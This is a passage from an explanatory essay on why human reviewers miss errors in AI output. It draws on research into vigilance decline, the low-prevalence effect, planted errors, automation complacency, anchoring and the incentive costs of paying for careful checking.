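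Whether mind wandering increases also depends on the task. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, found that unintentional mind wandering increased towards the end of a task that required people to hold back responses, but stayed level in the simpler Psychomotor Vigilance Test. Seli (2018) also found that people adjust how much their minds wander when they expect the demands of a task to change. Someone reviewing a long AI-generated report might likewise let their mind wander during the boilerplate and refocus for the conclusions, which would do little harm if the errors were in the conclusions.

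The resource-control account's more distinctive claim is that executive control weakens. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested this claim in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, using data from 589 people (617 before exclusions). For 33 minutes, participants saw rows of five arrows and, in most trials, reported which way the middle arrow pointed. They responded more slowly when the other arrows pointed the opposite way, and the size of this slowdown measured how well they could control their attention. In a fifth of the trials, the middle arrow was out of line, and participants had to press a different key.

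Control weakened during the session, and detection of the misaligned arrows fell. The fall was steeper among people whose control weakened most, but the correlation was only −0.14, so one decline accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Detection also fell in the third of people whose control had not weakened. The measure of change in control was unreliable, which would make a real link look weaker than it is. Luna and colleagues conclude that something else must contribute. They also cite an experiment in which tiring people's executive control before a vigil had no effect on the decline in detection.

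The account is vague about why control weakens. Its proponents suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn that targets are unlikely. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* calls this explanation somewhat abstract. The explanation implies that a reviewer who rarely finds an error would relax sooner, but it doesn't specify how many correct outputs that would take.

### Rewards and better things to do

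*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes a reason why people might withdraw attention while still able to continue. The mental processes that a task needs can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them for one task means giving up others. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative. People weigh this cost against the benefits of the task, mostly without noticing, and experience a growing cost as effort. When an alternative becomes more valuable than the task, attention moves to it and performance drops.

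*Feeling the force* gives daydreaming as an example of an alternative that is always available and immediately rewarding. It also explains that time matters in this model because, if the reward for the whole task is fixed, each further minute of work worsens the balance of cost and reward. Peter Hancock, another critic of depletion, has argued that the decline arises because someone else imposes the vigil on the observer. This would fit the opportunity-cost model, since a person who chose the task presumably values it more.

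The depletion and opportunity-cost explanations predict different effects from a reward offered late in a session. If attention has run out, a reward should not restore it. In a study by Hopstaken and colleagues, people worked for two hours, and over that time their performance declined and their pupils widened less in response to the items. Both measures recovered when the researchers offered an incentive. In another study, an unexpected payment after 60 minutes only partly reversed the decline. People may therefore keep some attention in reserve, but the partial recovery in the second study could mean that money can't reverse all of the decline, or that the payment was too small.

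Rewarding people throughout a session has worked less well. In an earlier study by Michael Esterman's group in Boston, rewards raised overall accuracy but did not reduce the decline. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) suspected that the decline persisted because the money still at stake shrinks as the session goes on. They tested this with photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds for ten minutes. People had to press a key for cities, which made up 90% of the photographs, but not for mountains.

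Everyone in the paid conditions started with $18. In one condition, people lost $0.25 for each mountain they responded to. In the other, they would lose all $18 if they responded to one mountain with a green outline, which they believed could appear at any time. It always appeared after the ten minutes that the researchers analysed, so the full amount was at stake throughout those minutes. Each experiment had 18 people, who did two sessions of the task. The table shows the average change in sensitivity (d′) per minute.

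| Experiment | First session | Change per minute | Second session | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 1b | One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 | No reward | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
| 3 | One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

A change of −0.08 per minute lowers sensitivity (d′) by about 0.8 over ten minutes. When the large loss came in the second session, sensitivity did not decline significantly in any of the three experiments. Practice alone cannot explain this, because sensitivity still fell when people faced small losses in their second session.

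The first sessions are harder to interpret. People in experiments 1b and 3 did the same thing in their first sessions, but one group declined sharply and the other did not. The average change across the two groups is about −0.07, close to the decline with small losses, so the threat of a large loss may not help people who are new to a task. The difference between the groups also shows how much results can vary with 18 people. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a new task uses up more mental resources, which would make depletion part of the explanation again.

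The students' sessions were also short. A threat that holds attention for ten minutes might not hold it for an hour, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a study in which rewards helped only briefly. The students also knew exactly what they could lose and roughly when. A developer who approves hundreds of harmless changes may know that one bad change could do a lot of damage, but that prospect is vague and distant.

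### What the accounts predict about rests and switches

Many results fit several accounts. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people look for targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. They expected overload when items came quickly and underload when items came slowly, while shifting priorities should make one task improve as the other got worse. Declines differed between measures and speeds, and they concluded that the results supported a combination of overload, underload and opportunity cost. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* similarly combines limits of energy, opportunity and processing capacity, and adds a gradual weakening of the brain's processing units. Such combinations may well be true, but they can explain almost any decline after the fact.

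Interrupting the task is a better test because the accounts predict different results. Suppose a reviewer checks AI-written code for half an hour, then spends ten minutes designing a difficult program. If depletion caused the decline and the design work uses the same resources, the reviewer should then check code no better than before the interruption, or worse. If monotony or a faded goal caused it, the reviewer should check better. Spending the ten minutes checking a different batch of code should not help under most of the accounts, although the novelty might relieve some boredom.

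The goal-habituation account makes the most unusual prediction, that even a few seconds away from the goal should be enough to counter the decline. Experiments with very brief switches test this directly, while those with longer switches test whether the second task has to differ in its goal or in its material. On the opportunity-cost account, a break or switch matters only if it changes what the reviewer would rather be doing. A reviewer who spends a break answering messages may return with fewer distractions, but one who starts an interesting project may find it harder to go back to reviewing.

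The predictions in the table follow from the most natural reading of each account, but proponents have not always stated them. The last column lists what proponents would have to specify before a failed prediction could count clearly against the account.

| Account | After a rest | After a switch to a demanding task | After a switch to a similar task | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
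| Resource depletion | Detection recovers, more so after a longer rest | No recovery, or a further decline, if both tasks use the same resources | The decline continues | What the resource is, how fast it refills and which tasks share it |
| Mindlessness | Brief recovery, if the rest breaks the routine | Detection recovers because the task is engaging | Little recovery, since the work is still monotonous | How much stimulation is enough and how long its effect lasts |
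| Goal habituation | Detection recovers, even after a short rest, if the observer lets go of the goal | Detection recovers, whether or not the task is hard | Recovery only if the goal changes | How different two goals must be |
| Resource control | Detection recovers if executive control does | No recovery if the task keeps straining control | The decline continues | Why control weakens and what restores it |
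| Opportunity cost | Recovery if the rest makes alternatives less tempting | Recovery if returning seems worthwhile, otherwise a further decline | Little change, unless the rewards differ | How to measure the value of each alternative in advance |

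## Why rare errors are missed even by fresh reviewers

Rarity makes people miss targets even when they are alert and have just started a task, which is called the prevalence effect. A rest or a change of task won't remove this effect, because these can only restore detection that declined during the session. Trying harder may not remove it either, because part of the effect is a sensible adjustment to how rarely targets appear.

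### The same search with fewer targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that a display had no tool. In 2007, Wolfe's group made the same comparison with realistic X-ray images of baggage, and people missed 20% of targets when half of the images contained one and 46% when only 2% did.

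Tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gave 20 young adults a similar search for tools and prompted them to take a break after every 200 displays. Half started with the rarest targets and half with the most common, and the order made no systematic difference. In the group under the usual rules, the miss rate was 10% when targets appeared in 50% of displays, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 31% when they appeared in 2%.

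Training does not stop people from missing rare targets either. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested airport security officers on five sets of images. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The officers were better at detecting them in the fourth set and kept some of this improvement in the fifth. Practice may have contributed, since the fourth set came after three others.

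The rarity of a particular kind of target also matters. In a smartphone game called Airport Scanner, players searched bags for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the source of these figures, draws on millions of searches, but the rarest items may also have been less familiar to players or harder to see. If AI errors follow the same pattern, a reviewer could be good at catching the wrong numbers they see every day but likely to miss an invented quotation that appears once a year.

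### A stricter criterion and an earlier end to the search

*Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) traces missed rare targets to two decisions. Observers decide whether there is enough evidence to call each item they look at a target, and when to stop looking and report that there is no target. As targets become rarer, observers demand more evidence and stop sooner. Someone checking an AI-written medical report might likewise dismiss an odd phrase as a matter of style, or approve the report before reaching the last paragraph.

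Wolfe and Van Wert also tested a target prevalence of 98%. If people were only rushing the answer that was usually right, they should have been faster to say that a target was present. According to the abstract reproduced in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010), they made more false alarms but did not give this answer any faster, so haste alone does not explain the change in criterion. The evidence that people stop searching early comes from response times and eye tracking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

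Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of 40% to 60% with one of 1% to 30%, most often 2% to 5%. Observers were much stricter about reporting a target at low prevalence, with an average difference in the decision criterion (c) of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity did not differ reliably (0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero). Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

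The average shift may be somewhat too large. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results, although Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are a more likely reason. They also could not obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Fleck and Mitroff's average hit and false alarm rates also show a change in criterion. The d′ calculated from these rates is about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4.

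Results from radiology are more mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff suggest pace may be the reason, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the observers in their own study took less than three seconds per display. A reviewer who reads a report carefully may therefore be less affected by low prevalence than one who glances at a series of permission prompts.

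Feedback on every item makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues estimate the increase at about one standard deviation, though the interval is wide (0.1 to 1.9). When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that the observer was right to report nothing, so the observer learns to expect no target. Reviewers of AI output seldom get feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it on every item may overstate how strict these reviewers become.

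Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous items into categories can start to over-report a category as it becomes rarer. In one series of experiments, as threatening faces became less common, people began to call milder faces threatening. A reviewer who judges whether AI answers are misleading might likewise start to flag trivial cases once serious ones become rare. In two recent experiments, on road hazards and on blood cells, withholding feedback removed the bias against reporting rare targets but did not reliably produce the opposite bias. Fleck and Mitroff found that observers missed more targets when targets were rare even without feedback, perhaps because they were told before each set how common targets would be.

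### When missing errors is the rational choice

A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should be stricter when errors are rare. Suppose that p is the prevalence and that x is the strength of the evidence against an output, measured from the midpoint between the two evidence curves. If the curves are equally wide, the curve for wrong outputs is e^(d′x) times as high at x as the curve for correct outputs. Flagging is worthwhile when

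p × e^(d′x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Solving for x gives the ideal criterion:

c = ln β / d′, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. At a prevalence of 1%, (1 − p)/p is 99. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is also 99, and a reviewer with d′ = 2 should set c at ln 99 / 2, or about 2.3. The hit rate is then Φ(1 − 2.3), or about 10%, so the ideal observer misses about 90% of errors. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1, c is 0 and the hit rate is 84%. The table gives the ideal criterion for a reviewer with d′ = 2 in these and other cases.

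| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, the reviewer in the third row catches one error and makes about 9.5 mistakes, nearly all of them misses. With c at 0, the same reviewer would catch eight errors but make about 159 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. Accepting everything unread would produce 10 mistakes, so if misses and false alarms were equally bad, reviewing these outputs would hardly be worthwhile.

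The 90% figure depends on the two curves being equally wide, which they probably are not. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites several studies in which the curve for harmless bags was about 0.6 times as wide as the curve for bags with a threat, possibly because some threats are much harder to see than others. Suppose AI errors vary as much, and the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad about as well overall as before (d_a = 2, where d_a is a version of d′ for unequal curves). If 1% of outputs contain errors and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ideal observer then misses about 61% of errors instead of 90%, because the most obvious errors still exceed a very strict threshold.

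A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless. It can be a rational response to the relative harm of misses and false alarms, as stated by a manager or assumed by the reviewer. Reviewers who haven't been told how to weigh the two may go by the consequences for themselves. A false alarm takes up their time and perhaps leads to an argument with a colleague, while a missed error may surface months later in someone else's work. If checking a false alarm takes ten minutes, a miss has to waste about two working days before a neutral criterion (c = 0) is the right choice at 1% prevalence.

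Reviewers can change their criterion, or how readily they flag something, when asked. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional screeners inspect 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item, and told them either to decide as usual or to flag more readily. The instruction shifted their criterion, but eye tracking indicated that it did not affect how they searched. Telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful may therefore do little to catch errors in paragraphs they never read.

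Money also has some influence. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. Fleck and Mitroff told observers that it was imperative not to miss a tool, yet at every prevalence the observers' criterion for reporting one was stricter than would be ideal if misses and false alarms were equally bad. Some of that apparent strictness may have come from ending the search too soon, which also lowers the hit rate without adding false alarms.

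Ending a search early can also be rational, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose that 1% of outputs contain an error and that one more minute of reading has a 20% chance of revealing an error if there is one. The reviewer then finds one extra error for every 500 extra minutes of reading, or more than eight hours. If half of the outputs contained errors, finding an extra one would take ten minutes. Whether eight hours is too much depends on how much damage the error would do, and a manager who wants thorough reading has to allow time for it.

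### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff had a simpler explanation for the misses in these experiments. When "no target" is nearly always the right answer, people get used to pressing that key and sometimes press it just as they notice a target. To test this, they let ten of their 20 observers reverse their previous answer by pressing another key during the next display. The table shows the miss rates for these ten before and after their corrections, and for the ten who could not correct their answers.

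| Prevalence | No corrections allowed | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

About 94% of the corrections reversed misses. Even observers who could not correct their answers were slower on the display after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong, so many of them had evidently noticed the target too late.

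Fleck and Mitroff's data do not support their conclusion that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them. The miss rate after corrections was still more than twice as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. With ten people and 20 rare targets each, they could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

*Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) used a baggage search, in which targets are harder to recognise than a tool among separate objects. Observers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even when they had to slow down and could correct their answers. Caruso and colleagues note that the effect was smaller than in the same group's very similar 2007 experiments, which gave feedback after every answer.

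Eye tracking also shows that people miss many rare targets because they never look at them, rather than because they press the wrong key. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, recorded the eye movements of 32 students searching for two rare letters among 24 items. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in about 18% of the displays that contained one, which accounts for more than half of the misses.

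Hasty responses therefore explain some misses, mostly in fast and easy searches. The review job most like these searches is approving an agent's actions one click at a time. A short delay before each action runs, with a cancel button, would let reviewers catch hasty approvals. The delay would not help a radiologist who never compared a sentence in the report with the scan.

### Bursts of common targets and planted errors

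Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that remedy, short bursts interrupted the search. Half the displays in these bursts contained a target, and observers learned after each answer whether they were right. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if observers had become more willing to report a target.

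The bursts seem to work by making observers overestimate how common targets are in the rest of the session, since observers get feedback only while targets are common. This may be why feedback on every item makes people less willing to report a target, while feedback only during a burst makes them more willing.

Lying to people about their performance can have a similar effect. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which observers found more targets after being told that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, exaggerated feedback about misses made people searching mammograms too ready to report cancer. An employer could hardly keep this up, because reviewers would check the supposed misses and stop believing the feedback.

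Planting errors is a more honest way to make targets common. The manager tells reviewers that some items contain deliberate errors, but not which ones. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of threats to X-rays of real bags. They use the results to monitor screeners, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training.

It is harder to tell whether threat image projection also helps screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outside researchers cannot easily check how the benefit depends on the images or how often they appear.

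Becker and colleagues tested two ways to reduce missed targets with 102 students, who looked for a T among L-shaped letters. Each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which had a target, once with an intervention and once without. About half of the students got a burst of 50 extra displays, half of which had a target, with feedback. The rest got 50 planted targets scattered through the session, also with feedback. Both interventions raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that a display had no target, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

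Scattered targets have a practical advantage over a burst because a manager can use them to track detection throughout a session. But the experiment used enough of them to raise overall prevalence from 10% to 25%. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, the field study of longer airport screening sessions, planted threats appeared in only about 2% of images. To raise prevalence from 1% to 10%, a manager would have to add 100 planted errors to every 1,000 outputs, or ten for each real one. If the reviewer in the earlier table treated all errors alike, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the ideal hit rate would rise from 10% to 46%, and false alarms among the 990 correct outputs would rise from fewer than one to about 18.

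*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted items did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each case. An advantage of double screening is that the second person spends all their time on real cases, though it can be expensive.

Another method is to change the question. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, even when no target was present. This greatly reduced the prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. But the effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was a target. Asking reviewers of AI output to mark the most doubtful passage in each document might make them read all of it, but they could still be too reluctant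 to call that passage an error.

### What reviewers learn from planted errors

Planted errors may help only with errors that resemble them. In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues had 160 students look for either a T or an O and varied how many of the 50 planted targets were each letter. The hit rate for a letter rose most when all of the planted targets were that letter, and did not rise when none were.

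The eye-tracking experiment suggests why. When one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, students tended to look first at items with a similar shape. In displays without a target, they did not look at more items than before. The overall hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%, mainly because students were more likely to look at the target. If every error planted in AI-written reports were a wrong number, reviewers might learn to check the numbers first and remain just as likely to overlook a missing finding.

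A fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether planted targets need feedback to be effective. The benefit did not differ reliably between students who received feedback and those who did not, so the higher prevalence seems to matter more than the feedback. The group with feedback found more targets overall (75% compared with 68%), but this may partly reflect differences between the groups' members. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because students without it missed about 30% of the planted targets and so could not learn from them.

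These experiments used letters that were easy to identify once seen, whereas an AI error may need careful reasoning to recognise. The letters also had no features in common, so the benefit of planted errors may carry over better to real errors that share some features with them. In the 2007 baggage experiment, the guns and knives in the bursts differed from those in the rest of the session, but the bursts still helped.

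Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted faults. A fault inserted by hand may differ in style from the surrounding text, or the same few faults may keep coming back. Reviewers' scores would then be a poor measure of how many real errors they catch. To account for familiarity, Sterchi and colleagues used prohibited items that screeners knew from training for half of their targets and new items for the other half, and treated these as two levels of difficulty. A manager could similarly add new faults regularly and score them separately. If reviewers catch far more of the old faults than of equally difficult new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones.

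The system's own past mistakes are probably the best source of planted errors, since they look like the errors reviewers need to find. But they don't include kinds of error that nobody has caught before. Whoever plants errors also has to make sure they are removed before anyone uses the output, because reviewers will miss some of them.

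## How an AI's record of being right reduces checking

Rare errors are easy to miss whether a person or a machine made them, but an AI's record of being right can also make reviewers check less. After weeks in which an AI system has nearly always been right, a reviewer may start to approve its outputs after a glance, or without opening them, which is called automation complacency. This is separate from the effect of rarity, which makes reviewers demand more evidence before they flag an output. Complacent reviewers examine less of the evidence.

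### How the habit forms

A new reviewer reads every output in full and finds few errors. Full reading starts to seem like wasted effort, so the reviewer turns to signs that are quicker to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes users who take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. When the system is reliable, outputs with these signs are usually correct, so the shortcut seems to work. Eventually the reviewer approves an error that a full reading would have revealed. The reviewer doesn't find out soon, if at all, so the habit continues.

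Less checking also makes the system look more reliable than it is. Suppose 2% of outputs contain errors and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the outputs they read in full. Among 1,000 outputs there are 20 errors. The reviewer finds 16 if they read every output, but only about three if they read one in five. Unless they keep count of how many outputs they have read, the system seems to have become five times as reliable, which gives them a reason to read even fewer.

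Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system missed many more of its failures. People detected failures well when watching the system was their only task.

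In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed and attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. Le and Kunz (2026) draw on this review in *When humans stop thinking*, where they describe complacency as a more or less conscious decision to put supervision last, on the assumption that the system is working. People are more likely to make that decision when several tasks compete for their attention, so doing a second task at the same time may encourage complacency. Switching tasks does not divide attention in this way, but the reviewer comes back with the same opinion of the system, so there is no obvious reason they would check it more.

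In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested more directly whether better AI leads to less checking. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm, which was more accurate for some than for others. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. They also judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI. The weaker AI was right 75% of the time, so it erred far more often than a system that people have come to trust through long use.

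### Looking at the evidence and still accepting the error

A reviewer can also read all the evidence and still agree with a wrong output because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion seen before forming a judgement. Requiring reviewers to open every file may help those who skip the evidence out of complacency, but those who anchor have already read it. They may do better if they write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.

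In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. They chose the correct category much less often when the suggestion was wrong, and the drop was largest among the least experienced radiologists.

Such a drop does not prove that the radiologists trusted the AI too much, because anyone who gives a suggestion some weight, even less than it deserves, will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. To find out whether people trust an AI too much, researchers have to compare the weight people give its suggestions with the weight its accuracy justifies.

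Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although the same shadow on a scan can mislead both. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. A radiologist who overlooks this may be too slow to accept a correction from the AI and too confident when the AI agrees.

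Other experiments found that doctors stuck to an AI's classification despite contrary evidence. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed just as often without the treatment as with it, but the doctors still considered it moderately effective. They appeared no better than laypeople at noticing that the classifications were wrong. Reduced checking is unlikely to explain this, because the doctors had the evidence in front of them. Part of the result may instead reflect people's tendency to overestimate useless treatments, which can occur without any AI.

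### Teachers and the AI label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, tested whether experts treat an error differently when they think an AI made it. In this preregistered experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, more than 1,300 teachers from Greece saw the same student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers randomly varied whether they told teachers that an AI or a fellow teacher had assigned the grade, and whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient. The teachers could then revise the grade, and the researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the revised grade and a fair one.

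When the grade was too harsh, this gap was 22% wider under the AI label, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the grade was too lenient, teachers corrected it at similar rates under either label. The 22% is a relative increase in the size of the gap, not in the number of errors overlooked. For example, if the gap averaged 5 points when teachers thought a colleague had graded too harshly, it would average about 6.1 points under the AI label.

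If the AI label had simply made teachers read the student's work less carefully, they should have corrected fewer of the lenient grades too. Megalokonomou suggests instead that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. That would affect how much weight the teachers gave the grade, which is closer to anchoring than to complacency. The experiment also gave teachers no record of the AI's past performance, and every grade was wrong, so it cannot show how they would respond after a long run of correct grades.

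Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers accepted these mistakes despite expressing distrust of AI. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how they treat its errors. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. These characteristics often go together, and the researchers could not assign them at random, so it is hard to say which of them matters.

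### Making reviewers answer for their checks

Le and Kunz propose that people neglect checking mainly because nobody holds them accountable for it. They ran six online experiments in which a total of 1,370 participants played employees reviewing AI output. In the first, some participants read that they had to verify the AI's posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that they were responsible only for basic checks and that no manager would review the posts. The table lists the error in each experiment and the main result. Complacency is a participant's own rating of how much they neglected to check.

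| Task | Error in the AI output | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts for a clothing shop | Two of the four posts were wrong, one about opening hours and one about free shipping | People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and more complacent people accepted more of the wrong posts |
| Summary of customer reviews, checked by 160 retail workers | It reported praise for colour options that the reviews did not mention | Same pattern, with no clear effect of work experience |
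| Promotional email for a car dealer | It extended an online-only offer to the showroom | Feeling less accountable went with complacency, but not with a belief that the AI was more expert |
| Refund request | It left out a missing charger | The link between low accountability and complacency was clear only when the task was complex and the workload high |
| Clinic schedule | It left out a break that the doctor had requested | Complacent people were less willing to check the AI when their work was closely tied to that of a team |
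| Letter about a warranty claim | It blamed the customer's power supply and ignored a possible defect | Complacent people were more inclined to accept the letter if their employer judged them on following procedure, but not if it judged them on results |

In the first three experiments, each additional point of self-rated complacency raised the odds of accepting a wrong output by roughly 40% to 75%. But these results are weak evidence that accountability would help reviewers catch errors. The analysis appears to use how accountable people felt, not the instructions Le and Kunz randomly assigned them, so naturally careful people could have produced the same pattern. Feeling accountable also had no reliable direct link with rejecting wrong outputs. Only the indirect link, through self-rated complacency, was statistically significant.

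The errors were also common. Half of the posts in the first experiment were wrong, and each of the other experiments had only one output, which was wrong. Participants had no time to learn that the AI was usually right. Le and Kunz therefore studied failure to check in general, which may have causes other than a good track record.

The warranty experiment suggests that employers should judge reviewers by results, since a reviewer can follow every step of a procedure and still miss an error. But when errors are rare, a reviewer who checks nothing gets nearly the same results as a careful one.

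### What it costs to pay for checking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation that pays a person to check an AI's output cannot observe how much effort they put in, so it can only base their pay on whether the final output is right. According to a partly AI-written summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to secure careful checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

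Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, present a more general model and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of it. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e), and corrects a wrong output with probability q(e). The final output is then right with probability

1 − p + p × q(e)

Suppose that the organisation pays R for each final output that is right. The reviewer's expected gain per output is

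R × [1 − p + p × q(e)] − c(e)

Most of the pay, R × (1 − p), comes from outputs that the AI got right, and the reviewer earns it without doing anything. Effort affects only the part that contains p × q(e). A reviewer who wants to maximise their gain increases their effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it would earn, which happens when

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here, q′(e) and c′(e) are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. If p falls to a tenth, R must be ten times as large to keep effort the same.

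In Yin and colleagues' simplest example, the chance of catching an error equals the reviewer's effort, so q(e) = e, and the cost of that effort is ½e². If we multiply the cost by ten and measure it in dollars, c(e) = 5e², and full effort on one output costs the reviewer the equivalent of $5. The condition becomes R × p = 10e. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch 80% of errors then has to pay R = $8/p, although the effort costs them only $3.20 per output.

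| Outputs with an AI error | Pay for each correct final output | Average pay per output | Errors caught in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $78.40 | 80 |
| 1% | $800 | $798.40 | 8 |
| 0.1% | $8,000 | $7,998.40 | 0.8 |

No organisation would pay $800 for a check that costs $3.20 in effort. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an organisation may instead delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Using an earlier model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) likewise found that organisations wanting human effort are more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

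These extreme figures depend on the assumption that pay can never fall below zero. If the organisation could instead pay a fixed wage and fine the reviewer $800 for each error that got through, then at an error rate of 1% the reviewer would have the same reason to make an effort, and a wage of $4.80 per output would cover both the effort and the expected fines. Employers can rarely fine people like this, but a doctor who could lose their licence over a missed tumour is in a similar position. The problem Bastani and Cachon describe is probably worse for reviewers who have little to lose from a missed error, such as people who label data for a small fee.

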